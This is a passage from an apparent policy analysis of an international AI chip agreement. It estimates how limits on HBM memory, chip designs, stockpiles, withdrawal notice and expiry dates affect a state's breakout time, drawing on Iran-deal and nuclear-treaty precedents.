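Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution instead called advanced fabrication China's main near-term bottleneck, because repeated DUV exposures reduce yields (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, given to a congressional committee in April 2026). Later evidence favours memory as the main bottleneck. CXMT decided to start producing HBM3E even though it might have to discard most of it, and Reuters' sources attribute the decision to Chinese chip companies' difficulty in getting enough HBM. Smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has no HBM,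 rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to TrendForce. On 25 November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it.

The HBM bottleneck may not last. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to assign 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and excludes the wait for the first chips.

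| Year | H100-equivalents a year | Time to make a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 120,000 | Over eight years |
| 2028 | About 1 million | One year |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | A month or less |

Epoch AI presents the 2030 case as a rough calculation, and the case assumes a larger expansion than analysts expect. Even a quarter of that output would make a million in about four months or less. An agreement that relied on China's memory shortage without capping HBM capacity could lose most of its margin within four years. A cap on tools would also need room for error, because CXMT could nearly triple its usable output just by matching SK Hynix's yield.

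### Replacing HBM with ordinary memory

A state without HBM could pair its logic dies with ordinary memory. This design needs far fewer connections, so it can also avoid some of the most difficult packaging. Huawei has probably done this in the 950PR. Epoch AI infers from a photograph that the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Huawei sells a sister chip, the 950DT, with the same logic die and HBM, which allows a direct comparison:

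| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Probably close to LPDDR, a type common in phones | HBM |
| Capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Peak arithmetic | Same | Same |

Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The 950PR's lower bandwidth has little effect when a language model processes a prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. But to generate an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new word or part of a word, so the 950PR would run at roughly 40 percent of the 950DT's speed.

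Patel and colleagues consider ordinary memory unsuitable for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many trial answers. It would hinder training on existing text less, because that work is more like reading a prompt. A state that broke out using chips with ordinary memory could therefore still attempt a large training run, though it would probably be slower.

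A state with good access to ordinary memory would lose no computing capacity as usually measured, in H100-equivalents, and breakout in the reference case would still take 7.7 months. If each accelerator counted for only 40 percent as much, breakout would take 10.2 months. A memory limit alone therefore adds between zero and 2.5 months if the state has a suitable chip design and can package the chips.

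Ordinary memory would be easy to find in a country like China. At 80 GB per accelerator, the reference state needs 48 million GB a month. If we assume for illustration that a wafer holds 1,500 GB of ordinary memory, that takes 32,000 wafers a month, an eighth of the 257,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT in 2026. The same amount of HBM would take about 100,000 to 130,000 wafers. A cap on ordinary memory tight enough to prevent its substitution for HBM would greatly harm phone and computer makers.

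Controlling the chip design would be a better safeguard. The circuits that connect a die to HBM don't work with ordinary memory, so a state whose only accelerator design used HBM would need new dies and photomasks to switch. Some designs put these circuits on small separate dies, as the 950PR seems to, so the state would have to replace only those dies. Inspectors could refuse to approve designs that separate the circuits in this way.

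### Three ways to limit designs

An agreement could restrict chip designs by banning new ones, holding the files in custody or approving each design before manufacture.

A ban on better chip designs would not lengthen breakout at first, because the state could use the designs it already has. If fully effective, the ban would later prevent better designs from weakening a cap on wafers. A fab making 2,000 wafers a month would then keep its breakout time of 22.7 months.

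Custody of accelerator designs would lengthen breakout much more if it worked, but design files are as easy to copy as a fab's recipes, and engineers can learn a lot from chips already on sale by cutting them open and tracing the circuits. If the reference state had no accelerator design and needed 18 months to create one, its first accelerators would arrive in month 24, and breakout would take 25.7 months.

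Even without the files, the engineers would remember which layouts worked and which failed. A state with a phone-chip industry would keep people with most of the necessary skills. They could design a new accelerator in an ordinary office, where satellites could not detect the work, and finish it before the state withdrew from the treaty. Other governments would then not notice the 18 months of work.

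Each manufacturing process has its own rules for placing transistors and wires, so engineers have to rework a design made for TSMC before SMIC can produce it. A treaty could let a state's companies design AI chips only for foreign fabs and bar its own fabs from making them. A state that obeyed would have to adapt a design after withdrawing, which might take a year. But adapting a design is office work, so a state could do it in secret before withdrawing.

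Requiring approval of designs before manufacture is the most practical of these rules, because each design has to pass through a mask shop and a fab that inspectors already monitor. Barnett and colleagues say that fab inspections could check that only authorised designs are made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors might examine designs for back doors in their security features, then compare a few randomly chosen chips with the approved design. They might have to repeat these tests throughout development. Like mask shop inspections, approval would add no delay once the state had withdrawn from the treaty.

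### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers chip design as part of its restrictions on research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Most of the article concerns AI software, but paragraph 1 also covers advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components, and the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips".

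A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the state monitored it and made it available for review. Members could not conduct, fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. The division could revise these classifications as technology changed.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for including hardware. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could also let states make chips outside the few complex factories that inspectors can watch. They don't mention fab breakout time in this article, but it would also lengthen, because the output of a capped fab would grow more slowly.

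The wording doesn't make clear whether improvements in production engineering count as advances in making chip components. For example, if CXMT raised its HBM yield from 25 to 70 percent, it could nearly triple output with the same tools. A strict reading would forbid this and preserve much of China's memory shortage, while a loose reading would allow it. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by capping usable HBM output at each plant and basing the tool limit on the best known yield.

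Article IX provides for checks on researchers, including interviews, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main chip companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They suggest that monitoring companies may be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because the industry is so interdependent that a small rogue group would struggle to build its own fab. This argument is convincing for manufacturing but much less so for design, which a few hundred engineers can do with computers and software.

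The draft's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Chip knowledge would be harder to contain because it is already spread across private companies in many countries. A more encouraging precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A treaty could similarly pay accelerator designers to work on other chips.

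### Who would accept the dependence

A state that relies on another country for packaging or memory gives that supplier power over all its AI chips, including permitted ones. The supplier could delay deliveries, raise prices or demand concessions on unrelated matters. It would also handle the state's dies and might learn its trade secrets. If the supplier broke out, it could seize any parts waiting in its plants.

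The host could also attach conditions to the finished chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a group of states with a monopoly on making the latest AI chips could require features such as location checks, limits on networking and remote enforcement. If a state withdrew from the treaty, these features would still restrict the chips it had already received, provided that it couldn't remove them, but not chips it packaged itself afterwards.

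Small and medium-sized states might accept these limits, since most have no advanced memory or packaging industry to give up. China would be the hardest to persuade, because its leaders would have to stop short of self-sufficiency and trust the same countries that now restrict its supplies. Chan compares China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project and says American export controls accelerated it. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole range of AI technology.

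Mutual dependence would answer part of the objection. If one state made the memory and another did the packaging, each would lose its own supply of new AI chips by cutting off the other. This would protect members that comply, but it has two weaknesses in a breakout. A state with many accelerators already in its data centres can manage longer without new ones, which favours the United States. States that left the treaty together could also combine their production steps. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea have the entire chain among them, so splitting production within that group would not reassure China.

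For the dependence to be equal, American chipmaking would also have to rely on China. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium and controls much of the supply of other materials that chipmakers and toolmakers use. Cutting these off could slow the construction of new fabs and data centres, but it would be unlikely to stop existing fabs within the few months of a breakout. Sending American dies to China for packaging would create a stronger dependence, but the US government would be very unlikely to agree to this for its best AI dies.

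Both governments might find it easier to depend on a third country. Malaysia and Singapore already have large packaging industries, and either could host inspected plants that finished American and Chinese accelerators. Each government would still fear that the other could pressure the host, and the United States would have to limit new plants like Amkor's.

A realistic bargain on memory might freeze China's HBM capacity near its present level in return for guaranteed imports. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to loosen its export controls on HBM during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. South Korea would have to deliver the memory in small lots as Chinese factories used it, because a large stockpile would defeat the purpose of the limit.

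## Limits on stocks of finished chips, wafers and memory

A state that already holds chips or chip parts can break out faster because it doesn't have to make them. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg for a similar reason. An AI agreement could cap the finished accelerators, logic dies, partly processed wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that a state keeps outside its declared data centres. This cap would not cover declared chips already in use, because the breakout quantity counts only new computing power.

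### How much time a stock saves

If output is constant, a stock equal to one month's production shortens breakout by one month. A stock of a given size therefore saves much more time for a state with little capacity than for one with a lot. The next table gives breakout time in months for the reference case.

| Limit on capacity | No stock | Stock of 400,000 H100-equivalents | Stock of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
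| None | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 90 percent of tools in storage, back in nine months | 14.0 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| 90 percent of tools destroyed | 22.7 | 16.0 | 9.3 |

If the tools are in storage, a stock of 400,000 H100-equivalents shortens breakout by less than a month, because it replaces chips that the state would have made at full speed once the tools were back. With a stock of 800,000, the state finishes before the stored tools yield any chips, so destroying the tools has no advantage over storing them. Stock limits therefore matter most where capacity limits are strict.

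These figures assume a stock of finished accelerators. A stock of parts saves less time, as the next table shows for a state that has enough of each item for a million H100-equivalents and can package 600,000 a month from the first day.

| Stock | Months to first accelerators | Months to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 0 | 0 |
| Tested dies, with HBM | 1 | 2.7 |
| AI wafers halfway through the fab, with HBM | 2.5 | 4.2 |
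| Tested dies, without HBM | 5 | 6.7 |
| HBM, without dies | 6 | 7.7 |

A stock of dies without memory shortens the reference state's breakout by only one month, because the state has to wait for new HBM. A stock of HBM alone doesn't shorten it at all, since new memory would arrive in time anyway. HBM stocks help far more when a state is short of memory. If the reference state could get HBM for only 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, a stock large enough for 400,000 would cut its breakout time from 16 months to 12.

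Parts also have to pass through any bottleneck the agreement has created. Suppose the fab with 2,000 wafers a month can package only 60,000 H100-equivalents a month. A stock of 400,000 finished accelerators still cuts its breakout time to 16.0 months, but enough dies and memory to make the same number of accelerators cuts it only to 17.7 months.

### Huawei's dies and memory

The largest publicly known stockpile of AI chip parts was Huawei's. Patel and colleagues reported 2.9 million TSMC dies. According to SemiAnalysis, these were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two. Government officials gave the Washington think tank CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs, according to the CSIS report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. CSIS's industry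 sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs got through advanced packaging, according to TrendForce.

Epoch AI's production estimates imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100. If Huawei had saved all the dies for 910Cs, they would have supplied between 600,000 and 930,000 H100-equivalents after packaging losses. TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). These teardowns are evidence of where the parts came from, but not of how many Huawei had.

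Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced export controls, and the compliance deadline.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks of this memory left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which used 7.6 million stacks at a packaging yield of 80 percent. At the same yield, the remaining stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

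The remainder is sensitive to both assumptions. It falls to 150,000 chips' worth if Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks, and to 215,000 with CSIS's packaging yield. Epoch AI also thinks smuggled HBM was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which would raise the remainder to 430,000. It expects Huawei to have used all of this by the end of 2026.

Huawei's stocks of dies and memory also didn't match. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought that many would remain unfinished for lack of HBM. Most of the old memory doesn't fit the newer Ascend 950DT, so it is useful only with 910C dies.

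### Ordinary inventories

Chip companies hold large stocks for commercial reasons. NVIDIA's inventories were worth $19.8 billion on 26 October 2025, almost twice as much as in January, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). For the quarter that ended that day, NVIDIA reported revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4 percent. The goods it sold therefore cost about $15.2 billion, and its inventories were equal to

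3 × 19.8 / 15.2 = 3.9 months of sales.

At NVIDIA's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents, 3.9 months of sales would be 7.5 million. This overstates the usable stock, because NVIDIA's inventories include raw materials and networking equipment, and many of the goods are probably with suppliers in Asia. But if an eighth of it were usable and in the United States, the country would have nearly a full breakout quantity in warehouses.

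### Chips with no known owner

Finished chips become harder to count after their first sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents public estimates of who has them. Epoch AI starts with the number of chips sold, then assigns them to owners using analysts' research, company statements and financial accounts. It puts the rest in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. It estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the computing power at the end of 2025.

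Koopmanschap and Barten use these data to estimate how many chips might be hidden, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company and another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Much less is publicly known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites.

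Governments could locate more chips by demanding sales records. AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of chips, but this estimate relies partly on customer records from NVIDIA and TSMC, which are least reliable for smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

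- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared from legal channels. Epoch AI allows for false allegations and failed deliveries, and assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. The median result is 530,000.
- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each probably sells, then adds chips that bypass this market. The median result is 700,000.

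The two agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible for the detection rate alone.

If the reference state had destroyed 90% of its tools but kept a similar undeclared hoard, its breakout time would be 17.8 months at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 11.7 months at the median. At the high end, it would already have its breakout quantity. Uncertainty about stocks could therefore matter more than any remaining uncertainty about the fabs.

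### Setting the ceilings

Negotiators could first decide how much breakout time they are willing to lose to stocks. For a fab that makes 2,000 wafers a month, one month of lost breakout time corresponds to a stock of 60,000 H100-equivalents. Negotiators would then have to divide the total allowed stock among finished chips, wafers and memory.

Unfinished chips would take up much of the ceiling. If the fab used all its wafers for permitted AI chips, it would always have 6,000 wafers in process and another month's output in packaging, together equivalent to 240,000 H100s. A ceiling that includes unfinished chips therefore also limits AI chip production. With a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, wafers in process would account for 30,000 and chips in packaging for 10,000, leaving 20,000 for spare dies and finished accelerators.

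To add these items up, inspectors need to convert each into H100-equivalents. Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues defines the unit by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so that speeds measured in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic are comparable. For dies and wafers, inspectors would also have to allow for expected losses.

Memory is harder to convert into H100-equivalents because chip designs use different amounts. The 13 million stacks held 16 GB each, for a total of 208 million GB. That would be enough for 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the H100's 80 GB per chip, but only 1.3 million if the memory went into 910Cs, before packaging losses. A treaty should assume the design that needs the least memory per H100-equivalent, since a state could switch to it. HBM also needs its own ceiling, because a declared stock of dies may look harmless when the state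 seems to have no memory for them, but HBM stacks are small and easy to hide.

Time limits would make the ceilings easier to enforce. A treaty could give owners 30 days to package a tested die and another 30 to deliver a finished accelerator to a declared data centre. Holding either for longer would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent. The limits matter most for dies and HBM, which can last for years in dry storage. Half-processed wafers are harder to hoard because their exposed surfaces deteriorate unless fabs pause them at certain steps.

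Inspectors would also need a register of serial numbers. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to gather its chip clusters into declared sites and list them, and must then update the list at least every 90 days. This is too slow for loose parts, because Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks in a month. The list also covers only clusters of AI chips, so it would probably miss HBM. A treaty could discourage stockpiling before the deadline by requiring states to account for everything their companies had received since a date before the negotiations became public.

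### A materials balance

Nuclear inspectors check declared stocks by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains. For a chip fab, the equation is

unexplained dies = opening stock + dies on finished wafers − scrap − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the fab with 2,000 wafers a month makes permitted AI chips for a year. Its true yield is 58 percent, but the state reports 50 percent and keeps the unreported chips.

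| | Reported dies | Actual dies |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| On 24,000 finished wafers, 65 each | 1,560,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Scrap | 780,000 | 655,200 |
| Shipped to packaging | 780,000 | 780,000 |
| Closing stock | 10,000 | 134,800 |

The reported figures balance, yet the state has hidden 124,800 good dies, enough for about 100,000 H100-equivalents after packaging losses. In four years it could accumulate 400,000 H100-equivalents if it also obtained memory for them. A fab this size that already has AI wafers on its lines can break out in 16.7 months, and the hidden stock would reduce that to 10.0 months.

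The balance is useful only if inspectors can check the scrap. They could retest a random sample of rejected dies. If the scrap still contained the working dies that the state had reported as faulty, 16 percent of it would work, and a sample of 20 would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one working die. But a careful state would replace those dies with faulty ones from elsewhere. A better check is to choose wafers at random and watch the fab test them before they are cut. With 100 wafers, inspectors could estimate the yield to within about 1.2 percentage points, which would still leave room to hide roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents a year. Defects tend to cluster on particular wafers, so inspectors would need a larger sample to reach that precision.

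The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a faulty die. NVIDIA sells the H100 with only 132 of its 144 processor blocks switched on, so that a die with a few defects is still usable. A state could set an unusually strict test, reject thousands of slightly damaged dies and use them after a breakout. The treaty should count toward the stock limit any die that can do a substantial part of its normal work, and require owners to grind up the rest within weeks.

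Chip accounts should begin when a blank wafer enters the fab. Baker explains that uranium accounts under the IAEA's older agreements did not cover mines and mills, so the agency couldn't check that they included all the uranium a country had mined.

### Retired chips, spares and military holdings

The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate were about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If chips last five years on average, owners would retire about 4.4 million a year. A country with a quarter of the stock would retire about 1.1 million a year, which is more than a breakout quantity. Many of these chips would still work, because owners often replace chips to save electricity or space.

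Article V, paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also forbids owners from destroying chips without oversight or salvaging parts without permission.

The rule prevents a state from writing off working chips as broken. The ban on salvage is also sensible, because a chip with a dead logic die may still have good memory. Patel and colleagues say that two distributors supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM, apparently so that buyers could remove the memory. But the paragraph sets no deadline for destruction. A state could declare a warehouse of surplus accelerators, keep them under inspection for years and use them after withdrawing from the treaty. A 90-day deadline would help, as would a rule that an owner receives a replacement only after handing in the old chip.

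Data centres need spare chips to replace those that fail. Spares equal to 2 percent of the computing power that the five largest American cloud companies had at the end of 2025 would have amounted to about 310,000 H100-equivalents, enough to shorten the small fab's breakout by about five months. A treaty could require spares to be kept under seal and released only after inspectors had confirmed a failure, as the Iran nuclear deal did for centrifuges.

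Armed forces will be the most reluctant to open their stores to inspectors. Article V does not exempt them, and an exemption would be dangerous because each 60,000 H100-equivalents in military warehouses would shorten the small fab's breakout time by another month. States have accepted comparable intrusion before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If governments still refused to let inspectors count military chips, the treaty could set a fixed military allowance, require that it be checked against the manufacturers' delivery records, and subtract it in full from the state's permitted stock.

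## Expiry dates, withdrawal notice and shrinking margins

A treaty that gives a breakout time of one year when it takes effect may give much less five years later. Its limits may expire, a member may withdraw, or technology may improve while the limits stay the same. Critics of the Iran nuclear deal worried most about its expiry dates, but the deal broke down before then because the United States withdrew. For AI chips, better algorithms could shorten breakout time faster than expiry or withdrawal would.

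### The Iran deal's expiry dates

Chin and Lincy, and the Institute for Science and International Security, list when the main limits were due to loosen, counting from January 2016.

| After | What was due to change |
|---|---|
| 8 years | Iran could expand its centrifuge factories and make 200 each of two advanced models a year, without rotors |
| 10 years | Iran could take its IR-2ms out of storage and start replacing its 5,060 IR-1s |
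| 13 years | Limits on the number of IR-2ms and IR-4s would end |
| 15 years | The 300 kg cap on enriched uranium, the 3.67 percent ceiling and the ban on enrichment at Fordow would end |
| 20 to 25 years | Special monitoring of centrifuge parts, and then of uranium mills, would end |

The institute projected that Iran's enrichment capacity would roughly triple between years 10 and 13, from about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year to 14,567, which would cut breakout time from 12 months to four. Strategic Simplicity's simplified model gives a similar fall, from 10.3 months to 3.5. In that model, breakout at the end of year 13 would have taken only 0.8 months without the 300 kg cap on stocks, so it was sensible to keep the cap for two more years. Iran intended to reach 100,000 SWU a year soon after year 13. With that capacity and no cap, breakout in the model would take about four days.

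President Obama conceded in an April 2015 radio interview that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by then. His administration argued that military strikes would set Iran back only a few years, and that Iran's duty not to build nuclear weapons would never expire. The institute thought the planned expansion would sharply raise tensions and the risk of war, possibly from year 9. It also doubted that Iranian enrichment could ever pay for itself, which made the expansion look more like preparation for a weapon.

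The deal's expiry dates were never properly tested, because the United States left in May 2018. By February 2020 Iran's breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, about what the institute had projected for January 2029. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025. Iran declared in October that the deal's restrictions had ended, and by late 2026 the deal was defunct.

### Staggered expiry for chip limits

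Limits on stocks should also be the last to expire in a chip treaty. Suppose the reference state has a fab that processes 2,000 wafers a month, all for permitted AI chips, and the limit on stocks expires first. After a year the state could have stockpiled 720,000 H100-equivalents, and breakout would take 4.7 months instead of 16.7.

Capacity could rise in steps with less danger. If the fab makes phone chips and stocks stay capped, the state could raise capacity from 2,000 wafers a month to 5,600 before its breakout time fell below a year. Tripling capacity, as Iran planned, would cut breakout time from 22.7 months to 11.6. The fall is smaller than Iran's because the six-month wait for the first accelerators doesn't change.

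These figures assume that nobody prepares for the expiry date. But a company that expected the cap to end in year 10 could start building a clean room in year 7, order scanners in year 8 or 9 and train staff in the meantime. Its new capacity might be running nine months after the cap ended, rather than two to four years after. Unlike Iran's enrichment plants, chip fabs make money, so companies would prepare even if their government did not intend a breakout.

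The Iran deal similarly let Iran make its advanced centrifuges without their rotors from year 8. The institute thought this would let Iran open and test its factories for much larger production. The equivalent in a chip treaty would be to let a toolmaker build scanners without their optics. A treaty with an end date should therefore cover clean-room construction and tool orders, as well as installed tools, until that date.

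### A five-year term with conditions set later

Finke proposes a much shorter agreement than the Iran deal. The paper assumes that the agreement caps the computing power used to train an AI and that its members are the NATO countries and China. It also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke surveys eight comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. They mostly set out how one state can leave, and none defines what success would end the treaty. Finke therefore grades seven possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, giving most weight to accuracy (whether a condition tracks the real danger), followed by national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

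| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
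| A condition agreed later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for relaxing limits, but it is hard to define. In a test Finke cites, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had relaxed its limits after the original test would have done so too early.

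Finke recommends combining several of the conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the limits on AI, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the Convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start.

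This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement about AI risk, but a five-year term suits fabs poorly. Few owners would destroy scanners that last for decades, and a new clean room begun in year 2 could be ready when the agreement ended. A state that wanted to leave could also block both the conditions and the extension. Negotiators could reduce these problems by making the limits on chipmaking tools last longer than the ceiling on training.

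### How much warning does notice give?

| Agreement or proposal | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years |
| Outer Space Treaty | 12 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| START I, INF Treaty and ABM Treaty (on missile defence) | Six months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), New START and Biological Weapons Convention | Three months |
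| MIRI draft | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | Four months |

If the reference state gives 12 months' notice and keeps to the limits until it leaves, other governments get far more warning. Even if the state secretly prepares its masks during the notice period, it needs another 5.7 months after leaving, for a total of 17.7 months. With four months' notice, the total is 9.7 months. But if the state starts making AI chips on the day it gives notice, it can finish in 5.7 months, less than halfway through a 12-month notice period.

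A state can also hire engineers, build power stations and expand its conventional packaging industry without breaking the rules. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and suspended its obligations at the same time. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned.

Finke chose four months because of a different danger, that a country outside the agreement might get enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre for them. Members would want to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a right of withdrawal, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no member could leave for about 14 years.

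The threat from an outsider is a good reason for having a quick way to relax training limits, but a weak one for releasing scanners, because they wouldn't increase the supply of accelerators for a year or more. So a treaty could have a four-month notice period for its training rules and a much longer one for its limits on fabs.

### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Under Article XV, a member may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must help inspectors certify that it won't be able to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if there was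 credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. If the reference state fulfilled them, it would have no advanced fabs left and would need years to build new ones.

A state that was leaving in order to make AI chips would have no reason to fulfil the conditions for withdrawal, because it would lose the fabs and chips that it could keep by staying. Its best choice would be to cheat or to leave without notice. North Korea did something close to this. It gave notice under the NPT in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it could therefore leave almost immediately. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these didn't stop the programme.

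The duties would still be useful against a state that left for other reasons, such as a change of government, and wanted to keep its trade. They would also make bad faith easier to recognise. Suppose the treaty required the optics of every advanced scanner to leave the country within 30 days of notice. If the state missed that deadline, other governments would have a clear breach to respond to, whereas they might otherwise spend months debating its intentions. If the state had prepared in secret and started AI wafers on the day it gave notice, those governments would have 4.7 months left to respond.

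Executive Council decisions need consensus, and Article XV doesn't exclude a withdrawing member from them. If the United States or China withdrew, it might therefore be able to veto every proposed destination for its own equipment.

### Moving infrastructure to third countries

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would permanently disable the clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could put key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

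Switches and licences would restrict only existing chips, so only third-country placement would lengthen a fab's breakout time. If the reference state had capacity for 2,000 wafers a month at home and the other 18,000 abroad, breakout would take 22.7 months, the same as if it had destroyed the surplus tools. But all 20,000 wafers a month would remain available to makers of phones and computers.

A host that seized the fabs would gain the chipmaking capacity the owner gave up. At 18,000 wafers a month, it could break out in 7.9 months if it had a suitable chip design, memory and packaging. A safer host would have no chip design, memory or packaging industry and would depend on other countries for supplies and repairs. It would also need protection, since the owner might try to recover the fabs by force.

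Moving existing fabs would be slow and expensive, so the rule is more practical for new capacity. Members could agree to expand AI chip production only in a third country, so that neither the United States nor China would be asked to give up a working fab.

### When the breakout quantity falls

Even if every member complies and nobody leaves, a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then fitted

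C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Suppose this continues under the agreement, and that training with a sixth of the computing power takes a sixth of the chips. After a year, the breakout quantity Q falls from a million H100-equivalents to about 167,000. For the fab with 2,000 wafers a month,

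T = 6 + 167,000 / 60,000 = 8.8 months

instead of 22.7. To restore the original margin, the state would have to reduce its production to about 333 wafers a month. After another year, the figure would be 56.

The uncapped fab's breakout time falls much less, from 7.7 months to 6.3, because most of it is the wait for the first accelerators, which better algorithms don't shorten. So as Q falls, provisions that delay the first chips keep much more of their value than limits on output do.

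If chip designs also improved at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the capped fab's breakout time after a year would fall to 7.7 months, the same as the uncapped fab's at the start. If the capped fab already made permitted AI chips at full capacity, its unfinished chips alone would amount to 240,000 H100-equivalents, more than the new breakout quantity.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

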